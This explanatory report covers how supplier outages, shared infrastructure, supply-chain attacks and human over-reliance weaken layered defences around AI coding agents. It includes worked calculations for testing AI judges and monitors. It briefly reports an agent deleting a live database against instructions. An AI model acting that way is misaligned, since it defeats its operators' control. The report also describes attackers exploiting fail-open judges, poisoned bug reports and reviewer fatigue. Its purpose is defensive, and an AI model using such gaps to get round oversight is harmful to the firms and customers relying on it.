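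Outages seem to have become more frequent. Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, studied 3.72 million reports from American users between January 2025 and April 2026. It counted a day of major disruption whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

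Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days of major disruption in early 2026, but the definition probably exaggerates how much its reliability declined. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 because it had far fewer users, which lowered the median for the whole period. As its use grew, a fairly ordinary fault could produce ten times the median number of complaints. The total for the other three services at least doubled, from at most six days in early 2025 to 12 a year later.

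These figures count complaints, not hours of downtime. Claude was disrupted at some point on 43% of days in early 2026. Even if its disruptions were unrelated to ChatGPT's, a firm using Claude as a backup could expect it to be disrupted at some point on about 43% of the days when ChatGPT was disrupted.

### Shared computers and networks

Suppose two suppliers are each down for 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from causes that stop both, the figure rises to about four and a half hours. The firm cannot tell from its contracts which figure is closer to the truth, because the shared causes may be several steps up the supply chain.

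Competing AI companies often rent computers from the same few cloud providers, and sometimes from each other. A fault at one provider can therefore affect several suppliers and the firm's own systems at once. In its account of an outage on 23 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) says an infrastructure provider's automatic maintenance spread to more network equipment than intended. The maintenance removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of one region, so OpenAI's services could not reach systems they relied on.

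Services started to recover after about three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on in more regions and blocked OpenAI's traffic, causing a second wave of failures that lasted up to three hours. OpenAI did not choose when those defences activated and had to work with the provider to lift them. OpenAI's customers had even less control over the defences and might not have known they existed.

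To address this, the booking firm should check where each service runs as well as who sells it. It could run a small downloadable model on its own computers as a backup judge. That model would probably miss more attacks than Claude, but it would keep working if every AI supplier failed. The firm should keep it outside the data centre that holds the live system.

### Users who all move to the same service

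An outage at one supplier can overload the others. For example, three suppliers of equal size might each be able to handle 30% more traffic than usual. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each receives 50% more traffic, more than it can handle. If two fail, the third can absorb only 15% of their users. Every firm that names the third supplier as its backup relies on the same spare capacity.

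Some users suggested that a surge of people switching from Claude and Grok caused OpenAI's trouble on 3 September, because it began more than an hour after those services went down. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity also all had problems one morning in June 2024. According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*, the trouble appeared first at ChatGPT, and Claude and Perplexity resolved theirs more quickly. That order would fit a rush of ChatGPT's users to the other two services, but it does not prove that one happened.

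The same process can occur inside one company. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 19 July, maintenance disabled one copy of a database that its services used to identify users. The remaining copies in the region could not carry the full load. Requests slowed or failed, which put more load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions, and protective controls then began rejecting requests. Engineers restored service by redirecting traffic manually, nearly 40 minutes after the problem began.

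A firm can pay its backup supplier to reserve capacity in advance. It can also reduce the capacity it would need in an emergency. If the booking firm's spare judge has to check only the 5% of actions that reach customers' data or the live system, a small allowance may be enough.

### A gateway to several suppliers

Many firms connect to AI suppliers through a gateway, a program that sends each request to one of several models and switches to another if the first does not respond. This makes a spare supplier much easier to use. But every request now passes through the gateway, which usually holds the access keys for all the suppliers.

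In the earlier example, two suppliers with unrelated outages were down at the same time for 13 minutes a year. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds almost nine hours. The total is still far below the 44 hours of downtime with one supplier, but nearly all of it now comes from the gateway.

A takeover of the gateway is more serious. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where they were available for about 40 minutes. These versions searched each computer they were installed on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

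LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers believe the breach began with Trivy, a security tool they used to scan their software for flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a wider campaign to a compromise of Trivy five days earlier. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload the poisoned versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the checks in LiteLLM's normal release process.

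A firm that used three AI suppliers so that it had backups could have lost the keys to all three at once. Switching supplier would not have helped, because the thief would have had the other keys too. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected, because that version specifies exactly which release of each component to install. The booking firm could also specify exact releases and wait a few days before accepting routine updates. It could also keep one supplier's key outside the gateway, with a simple direct connection to that supplier for emergencies.

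### Losing a supplier by law

A supplier can become unavailable to some of its customers even when its systems are working. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

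The appeals court ruled two to one on 25 September. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. During those months, a customer could not have known how long a ban would last or exactly which of its work the ban would cover.

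If the booking firm sold rooms to the military under a contract that excluded Claude, it might have to remove Claude from its judge, its alert ranking and its reviewer's summaries at the same time. A spare model meant for a three-hour outage would have to do the job permanently. If the firm's agents already used an OpenAI model and it moved the judge to the same model, it would lose whatever protection it had gained from using two. It would also need to measure the new judge's misses and false alarms before relying on it.

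### The security update that stopped 8.5 million computers

Before AI services became common, the clearest case of a safeguard becoming a single point of failure involved CrowdStrike, an American security company. Its Falcon software checks each computer for signs of attack and runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. Windows computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

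CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a new file that made the software read 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have touched. Several separate checks missed the error because none of them tested whether the program supplied all 21 inputs. The program that validated new files was also built to expect 21, and earlier tests had used a setting that accepted any value for the last input, so the software never needed to read it.

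CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. The affected computers included some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff often had to repair each computer by hand, so the disruption lasted for days. At some firms, the computers needed for the repairs had crashed too.

The attack-detection software did more harm than an AI judge could do by going offline, because it could stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a few customers first, and it later introduced staged releases. Staged releases would not have helped on 3 September, when the fault lay in the suppliers' own systems. A firm can still decide in advance what its systems will do when a remote safeguard does not respond.

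### When the booking firm's judge is unavailable

If the firm's agents and judge both run on Claude, an outage will often stop both. The outage on 3 September probably would have done so at a firm that ran its agents on Opus 5 and its judge on Opus 4.8, which were the last two models to recover, according to IsDown's copy of Anthropic's updates.

Using a different supplier for the judge makes outages more dangerous in one respect, because the agents can keep working while the judge is down. With agents on an OpenAI model and a judge on Claude, the judge would have been down for 2 hours 53 minutes and the agents for only 34 of those minutes, on OpenAI's figures. In the other 2 hours 19 minutes, agents taking 10,000 actions a day, spread evenly, would have taken about 965 actions without a judge, one of them harmful.

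Suppose 60% of those actions only read code, 35% change or test code in a separate copy, and 5% affect customers' data, the live system or outside addresses. The firm has several options:

| Response to the outage | Actions that go ahead | Actions that wait | Can an agent send out customer records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 965 | 0 | Yes |
| Fail closed | 0 | 965 | No |
| Fail closed, except for reading code | 579 | 386 | No |
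| Fall back to rules with reduced permissions | 917 | 48 | No |

**Failing open** keeps everyone working, and the rule layer and the human reviewer would still stop most of the dangerous changes. But only the judge prevents the theft of customer records, so the firm would have no protection against that during an outage. An attacker would also know when to act, because Anthropic posted its first notice at 6:26, three minutes after the trouble began. The firm's average miss rate over the year might hardly change, but it would miss every attempt to steal customer records by someone who waited for an outage.

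**Failing closed** prevents the theft but stops all the agents' work. If Claude had been unavailable for just half an hour on each of its 39 disrupted days in early 2026, the firm would have lost almost 20 hours in three months. Staff who lose that much time may look for a way to switch the judge off.

Claude Code's judge is close to the third option. The agent can use a fixed list of read-only tools, such as file reading and text search, without consulting the judge. If the judging model is down, Claude Code reports that the model is "temporarily unavailable" and cannot determine whether an action is safe. Claude Code also denies an action if the program cannot read the judge's reply, or if a separate safety check refuses the request to the judge. Denying the action in these cases matters because an attacker might write text designed to cause those failures.

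**Falling back to reduced permissions** recovers most of the remaining work. At the booking firm it could happen in five steps:

1. An ordinary program, outside the agents' control, notices that the judge has failed to answer several requests in a row. One missing answer blocks one action but does not start the fallback.
2. The program replaces the agents' credentials with weaker ones. The database refuses to show them customer records, the network blocks outside addresses, and the live system rejects their changes.
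3. The agents keep reading, editing and testing code in a separate copy that contains only invented customers. The rule layer still checks each command.
4. The 48 actions that need more access wait in a queue. A member of staff can carry out an urgent one directly.
5. When the judge returns, it checks each waiting action before the action runs. The program also confirms that the action still makes sense, since a guest may have changed a booking in the meantime.

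The second step works only if the database and the network enforce the limits themselves. Telling the agents to be careful would not stop an agent that a poisoned bug report had already misled. The agents must also be unable to restore their own permissions, and the firm has to rehearse the switch, because an untested fallback may not work.

The firm could add a second judge between the third and fourth options, so that the reduced permissions take effect only if both judges are down. On 3 September, a firm that switched from Claude to an OpenAI judge would still have needed the reduced permissions for between 34 and 93 minutes. A second judge is therefore more useful for shortening the interruption than for replacing the fixed limits. In a legal ban, the queue would never clear, so the firm would have to approve a replacement judge before restoring the agents' full permissions.

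### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating a shared supplier as a risk to a whole industry. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology services in general, so it also covers an AI judge that a bank rents from a supplier.

Under DORA, a financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Before it relies on a supplier for a critical or important function, it must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace, and whether it already depends on the same supplier or on closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives and the risks of long chains of subcontractors. It needs an exit plan for services that support such functions. DORA does not ban reliance on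 one supplier or require every firm to have two.

These duties would help a bank find some of the hidden links. A bank that used Claude with Grok as its backup should ask where both run, and might learn that both depend on computers in Memphis. But it can assess only what its suppliers disclose. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that when several suppliers fail together and no clear cause emerges, customers cannot judge how likely such failures are to recur.

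DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector as a whole. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Supervisors could therefore directly oversee the cloud providers through which many banks reach AI models, but not these two model developers.

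The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities in the world's largest economies, and its advice is not binding. Its report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identified dependence on a few suppliers of specialised chips, cloud services and models as one of the main ways AI could threaten the financial system. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks, and suggested ways to measure how critical, concentrated and replaceable the suppliers are.

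A hundred banks might each have a sensible plan to move from one AI supplier to another, and they might all have chosen the same alternative. Each plan could pass a test on an ordinary day and still fail if all the banks switched at once. No bank can see this problem alone, but regulators who collect all the plans could add up the capacity the plans assume and ask the alternative supplier whether it has that much to spare.

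## Whether human review supplies an independent check

Many firms guard against correlated AI failures by having a person review the AI's output. People do not learn from the same data as language models, and an outage at an AI supplier does not stop them from working. But whether a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's depends on how the firm organises the review. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

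### Reading the AI's verdict first

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured this effect in professional security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of an AI agent from Microsoft, where Bono works, and a control group worked without AI. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono introduced mistakes by giving some malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict with a plausible reason.

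When the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent correctly flagged malicious emails, the analysts missed 12% and the control group missed 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. The control group did about equally well on both sets, so the wrongly cleared emails were no harder to recognise. Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails, because the analysts with AI saw the wrongly cleared ones later, among harmless emails.

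Suppose the booking firm's judge misses 10% of harmful changes, and its reviewer checks every change and performs like these analysts. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 harmful changes.

| | Reviewer does not see the verdict | Reviewer sees the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's misses among the 900 changes that the judge flags | 162 | 108 |
| Reviewer's misses among the 100 changes that the judge approves | 17 | 46 |
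| Reviewer's own miss rate | 17.9% | 15.4% |
| Joint miss rate | 1.7% | 4.6% |

Seeing the judge's verdict slightly lowers the reviewer's own miss rate but nearly triples the rate at which both miss a change, because the reviewer now tends to miss the same changes as the judge. A firm that multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 1.5% to get through. The reviewer is still worth having, since the judge alone would miss 10%.

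Hiding the judge's verdict from the reviewer would not solve the problem at the booking firm. The reviewer knows that the judge has approved every action that arrives, because it blocks the rest, and people may be less careful when they know that another safeguard has already checked an action.

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless emails, compared with 35% in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts should skip emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. That would save a lot of time, but analysts caught 54% of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared, and the firm would lose those catches.

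AI can also influence where a reviewer looks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and mostly looked at the lines it flagged. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A newer model would probably flag more of the serious faults, but reviewers might still neglect the rest of the code. The AI-written summary that the booking firm's reviewer reads could have the same effect.

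Some people defer to AI advice less than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. On easy identification tasks, the cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. Either military training or the way the academy selects its students might explain this.

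### Too many prompts

Anthropic compared people with its own AI classifier in a test published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, put a clearly dangerous command in one of the permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

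The published totals also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, leaving 110 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, about 100 joint misses would be expected. The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so the excess probably came from commands that were hard for both to recognise. But the main problem was that the testers missed nearly everything, so even full independence would have helped little.

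Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the booking firm's staff would. However, Anthropic's data from real users support the same conclusion. These users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Several of Yang's conclusions about AI judges depended on whether a referral to a person counted as a catch, and a referral that arrives after 50 routine prompts may be little better than a miss.

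Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run.

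According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on AI every day might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 1,443 procedures performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of unaided procedures in the three months afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix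 of patients could explain some or all of the decline.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool but showed no clear lasting gain or loss.

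Experiments on programming and mathematics are more worrying, though they mostly measure failure to learn new skills rather than experts' loss of existing ones. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz about concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are skills a reviewer needs. Developers who handed most of the work or the debugging to the AI averaged 24% to 39%, while those who used it in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, averaged 65% to 86%.

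*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had used AI for fraction problems for 10 to 15 minutes then solved 57% of problems without it, while people who had never had it solved 74%. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% in a second experiment, which corrected a flaw in how the first one excluded participants. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's later unaided scores.

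The booking firm cannot derive a figure for its own reviewers from this evidence. The doctors found growths in more than a quarter of procedures, so they had frequent practice, while a code reviewer may see one harmful change in a thousand. Code reviewers also face attackers who change their methods. Both differences suggest that security skills could fade faster, but this needs direct measurement. The security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance above AI hallucinations as a concern, and the paper suggests comparing senior and junior analysts with and without AI.

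### What people are still needed for

Ghanem accepts that another model, an ordinary testing tool or a mathematical proof can often do routine checking better than a person, but sees three jobs that these cannot take over:

- **Deciding what the system should do.** If the booking firm's specification never says who may see guests' passport numbers, an AI might notice the gap and suggest a rule, but the firm has to decide what the rule should be.
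- **Taking responsibility.** Current law and governance standards hold people and organisations responsible for an AI system's risks. A manager who will have to answer for a breach has a reason to insist on better safeguards beforehand.
- **Ordering a halt.** An attacker who has compromised a model may have compromised every check that runs on it. An ordinary program outside the model can trigger the halt, but someone has to set its thresholds and decide whether to trust it.

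None of these jobs requires anyone to approve individual actions. Ghanem therefore separates the operator, who approves or performs actions one at a time, from the supervisor, who sets limits in advance and checks a sample afterwards. An accountable owner sets the policy and should not belong to the team that builds or runs the AI. A firm can need this owner even when the system's individual actions don't need an operator.

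### When a human decision is worth the delay

Ghanem gives five criteria for deciding how much an AI may do alone: how much harm a mistake would cause, whether the firm can undo it, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. Reversibility matters most. In 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, but the data could be restored from a stored snapshot. The table applies the criteria to the booking firm.

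| Action | Main consideration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking alerts | A mistake is easy to correct and changes nothing in the live system | The AI |
| Blocking a suspicious login for an hour | Waiting could let a thief in, and the block ends by itself | The AI, within limits that the supervisor has set |
| Changing the code that checks passwords | A mistake could expose every account, and there is time to review it | An operator |
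| Sending customer records to a new address | Nobody can retrieve the records, and an attacker may have written the request | An operator |
| Changing who may see passport numbers | This changes the specification | The accountable owner |

A rough calculation can settle many other cases. Suppose that, among changes of a certain kind that pass the automatic checks, one in 2,000 is harmful and would cost the firm $100,000, and that a reviewer catches 54% of the harmful ones. Each review then prevents an average of $27 of damage, which may justify a few minutes of a developer's time but probably not a day's delay to an urgent repair. If each harmful change would cost only $1,000, a review would prevent an average of 27 cents of damage.

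These criteria are reasoned judgements. Ghanem presents a related, untested hypothesis that when there are many actions, checking a sample of those within well-chosen limits catches more harm than asking a person to approve every one. Anthropic's results show how poor approval can become, but they do not compare it with sampling.

### Keeping the review independent

The most direct remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. At the booking firm, the reviewer would read the original task and the proposed change, without the AI's summary, before the judge ruled on the change. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide first has reduced over-reliance on AI, but *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying the AI's advice may lead experienced analysts to ignore it when it is right.

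Recording a first judgement does not stop people from abandoning it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from each image before seeing an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 38 of those they had been right the first time. The firm should therefore stop a change if either the reviewer's first judgement or the judge's verdict is against it. That would keep the benefit of both checks but cause more false alarms.

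It is less clear whether the order affects overall accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, but the difference was not significant. Clinicians without AI averaged 75%. An average score can stay the same even if people make more of the same mistakes as the AI, as they did in the booking firm calculation. Testing Ghanem's hypothesis that seeing the verdict first increases shared misses therefore requires counting those misses.

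Planted test cases can reduce reviewers' tendency to miss rare things. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets, with no more false alarms, when the researchers added displays with known targets and told them afterwards where the target was. With two kinds of target, however, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. If the booking firm planted only database deletions, its reviewer might get no better at noticing data theft.

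*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners practice and measures how many threats they find. A software firm could similarly add harmful changes to the ones its reviewers check, as long as its systems never run them.

The case for limiting the number of reviews is strong in principle, but fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a fixed budget and contrasts a safeguard that requires five decisions a day with one that requires 500. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who set rules in advance received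 about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action individually. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me" and then approved the actions when prompted. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study does not show that fewer prompts made people less careful.

Regular practice without AI has the least direct evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends it, along with moving people between assisted and unassisted work, but the skill studies do not test whether either measure prevents a decline in skill. The booking firm could try it cheaply by having its reviewers check a few planted changes without AI each month. If they missed more over time, the firm could increase the practice or stop relying on those reviewers for decisions where a mistake would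 do the most harm.

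## How to test a layered defence as a whole

Planting harmful changes among a reviewer's ordinary work shows how often the reviewer misses one. It does not show how often every layer misses the same one, or what happens when something that several layers rely on stops working. To find out, the booking firm could test its whole defence in five steps:

1. Map what each layer depends on.
2. Run every layer on the same labelled cases and count the harmful ones that all of them miss.
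3. Attack the assembled system.
4. Break shared components on purpose.
5. Have outside testers attack the live firm without warning its staff.

The firm's results below are invented to show how the calculations work.

### Mapping dependencies

The firm lists each layer's model, supplier, computers, controlling account and input, and marks in bold anything that appears more than once.

| Layer | Model and version | Supplier or location | Controlling account | What it reads |
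|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | None | **Firm's data centre** | **Main administrator** | **The command** |
| Rules | None | **Firm's data centre** | **Main administrator** | **The command** |
| Judge | **Opus 4.8** | **Anthropic** | Judge's own key | **The command**, the bug report, **the agent's description** |
| Reviewer | **Opus 4.8**, for the summary | **Anthropic** | Staff login | The summary, **the agent's description** |
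| Monitoring | **Opus 4.8**, for ranking alerts | **Anthropic**, **firm's data centre** | Monitoring login | Activity on the live system |
| Backups | Opus 5, for restoration | **Anthropic**, **firm's data centre** | **Main administrator** | The live database |

Layers have to share some things, since any check on a command has to read the command. For each of the other shared items marked, the firm can either separate the layers or plan a drill to see what happens when the item fails.

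The map may be wrong, so the firm should check it. Ghanem suggests injection canaries, which are harmless pieces of marked text. The firm could put an unusual phrase in a bug report and search for it in the records of what each layer received. If the phrase turned up in the reviewer's summary, the reviewer would also depend on the bug report, a dependency missing from the table.

The map should also cover outside software. In a joint statement in May 2026, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, said they expect firms to be able to identify, monitor and manage the external applications, libraries and services in their networks.

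### Counting joint misses and removing layers

The firm next collects 1,000 harmful changes, all large enough to need a reviewer, and 1,000 harmless ones. It must test every layer on every change. It can't use its ordinary records instead, because they don't include the judge's verdicts on changes that the rules blocked.

Suppose the rules miss 150 of the harmful changes, the judge misses 100 and the reviewer misses 200. If the layers were independent, all three would miss about three. They actually miss 12. The firm can then recount the same verdicts with one layer left out at a time:

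| Layer removed | Harmful changes that get through | Increase | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – |
| Rules | 60 | 48 | 9 |
| Judge | 36 | 24 | 3 |
| Reviewer | 20 | 8 | 14 |

The reviewer catches 800 harmful changes, but only eight that no other layer catches. This may be because, as the map shows, the judge's model writes the summary that the reviewer reads. The firm could repeat the test with different reviewers who do not see the summary. Suppose they miss 210 harmful changes, slightly more than the first reviewer did, but only five get past all three layers. The new reviewers would then catch 15 harmful changes that no other layer catches, up from eight.

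Thefts of customer records need their own set of test cases. Removing the judge would let all of these thefts through, so a removal test on this set can expose a single point of failure that an average over all attacks would hide.

Even Yang's weaker rule engine, which missed 86% of harmful actions, caught two or three that got past each group of three judges, when referrals to a person counted as misses.

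The cases also need reliable labels and realistic conditions. For one of Yang's sets, an independent person relabelled 224 cases and disagreed with 31 of the original labels. Yang discarded those 31 cases, which made the remaining labels more reliable but probably removed some of the hardest cases. When three judges received a sample of actions one at a time instead of in batches, 10% to 16% of their verdicts changed. The firm should therefore present actions to its judge exactly as the live system does.

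### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring whether a checker tends to miss the flaws that a particular builder makes:

coincident-failure ratio = observed escape rate ÷ (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on other flaws)

The escape rate is the share of all the builder's changes that contain a flaw and get past the checker. If the builder and checker fail independently, the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate should be 1. A higher ratio means that they fail together more often. The "other flaws" must come from somewhere other than the builder, because otherwise any blind spot that the two share would raise both rates and would not show up in the ratio.

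Suppose specialists examine 2,000 changes written by the firm's agents and find flaws in 100, or 5%. The judge misses 30 of these, so 1.5% of all changes carry a flaw past it. It also misses 36 of 300 flaws that outside programmers planted, or 12%:

coincident-failure ratio = 0.015 ÷ (0.05 × 0.12) = 2.5

Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a checker can be independent of a builder on one type and correlated with it on another.

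| Type of flaw | Agents' flaws missed | Planted flaws missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to check input | 6 of 60 | 18 of 180 | 1.0 |
| Wrong rule about who may see data | 24 of 40 | 18 of 120 | 4.0 |
| Both types | 30 of 100 | 36 of 300 | 2.5 |

The firm should therefore concentrate on the rules about who may see data, perhaps by sending every change in those rules to a person. The true ratio, estimated at 4.0, could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6.

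A high ratio may mean that the agents' flaws are harder to find than the planted ones, rather than that the agents and the judge share a blind spot. The firm can check this by giving both sets of flaws to an unrelated checker. If that checker's ratio is also about 4, difficulty is the likelier explanation.

For two layers that check the same actions, the equivalent figure is their joint miss rate divided by the product of their separate miss rates. In Yang's test, it was about 4.7 for Haiku and Opus, and 0.9 for Opus and the rule layer. A defence with a low ratio can still be unsafe. For example, when one layer misses half of all attacks, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if the other layer catches none of the attacks the first one misses.

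### How many cases are enough

A test may find no joint misses simply because it is too small. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3 ÷ n

| Harmful cases with no joint miss | Highest plausible joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% |
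| 560 | 0.53% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In one of Yang's sets, every pairing of the rule layer with a judge stopped all 129 harmful actions, so the set could not show which pairing was best. On the full 560 actions, the rule layer and all four judges together missed two, so their true joint miss rate could be as high as 1.1%.

If the booking firm faces ten harmful actions a day, stopping all 560 test cases cannot rule out a harmful action getting through about every 19 days. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, the firm would need to test about 3,000 cases with none getting through all the layers, or about 4,700 if one did.

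These figures assume that the cases are a random sample of the attacks the firm will face. Three thousand rewordings of ten attacks provide little more evidence than the ten originals. AI can write new cases cheaply, but cases written by the judge's own model may leave out attacks it does not recognise.

People cannot carefully review thousands of test cases, but to estimate the joint miss rate, they need to see only the harmful cases that both the rules and the judge missed. In the firm's test, there were 20 such cases out of 1,000, few enough to mix into reviewers' ordinary work. A full removal test requires them to review more cases, because it also counts the harmful cases that get through when either the rules or the judge is removed.

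### Attacking the assembled system

Testing layers separately can give misleading results because layers affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their chatbot safeguards together, leaving out the AI checking model, which stopped nearly everything. The results for each safeguard alone implied that attacks would succeed for 47% of harmful requests with all six in place, but they succeeded for 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so adding the other five achieved less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than the stronger safeguard in it did alone.

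The effect on harmless requests was larger. Based on separate tests, the seven safeguards together should have refused 60 of 100 harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, so others received text that was not in their separate tests. The chatbot was a small model from 2023, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer systems.

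At the booking firm, an agent may try a different command after the judge rejects one. A test of single commands would miss the second attempt, so the firm should also run whole tasks, with every layer in its usual order, and record whether the harm occurred.

### Breaking things on purpose

Labelled cases mostly test layers that are working normally. To see what happens when something fails, testers can cause the failure deliberately, which is called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to happen. Netflix made fault injection well known with its "Simian Army", which caused failures in its live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents.

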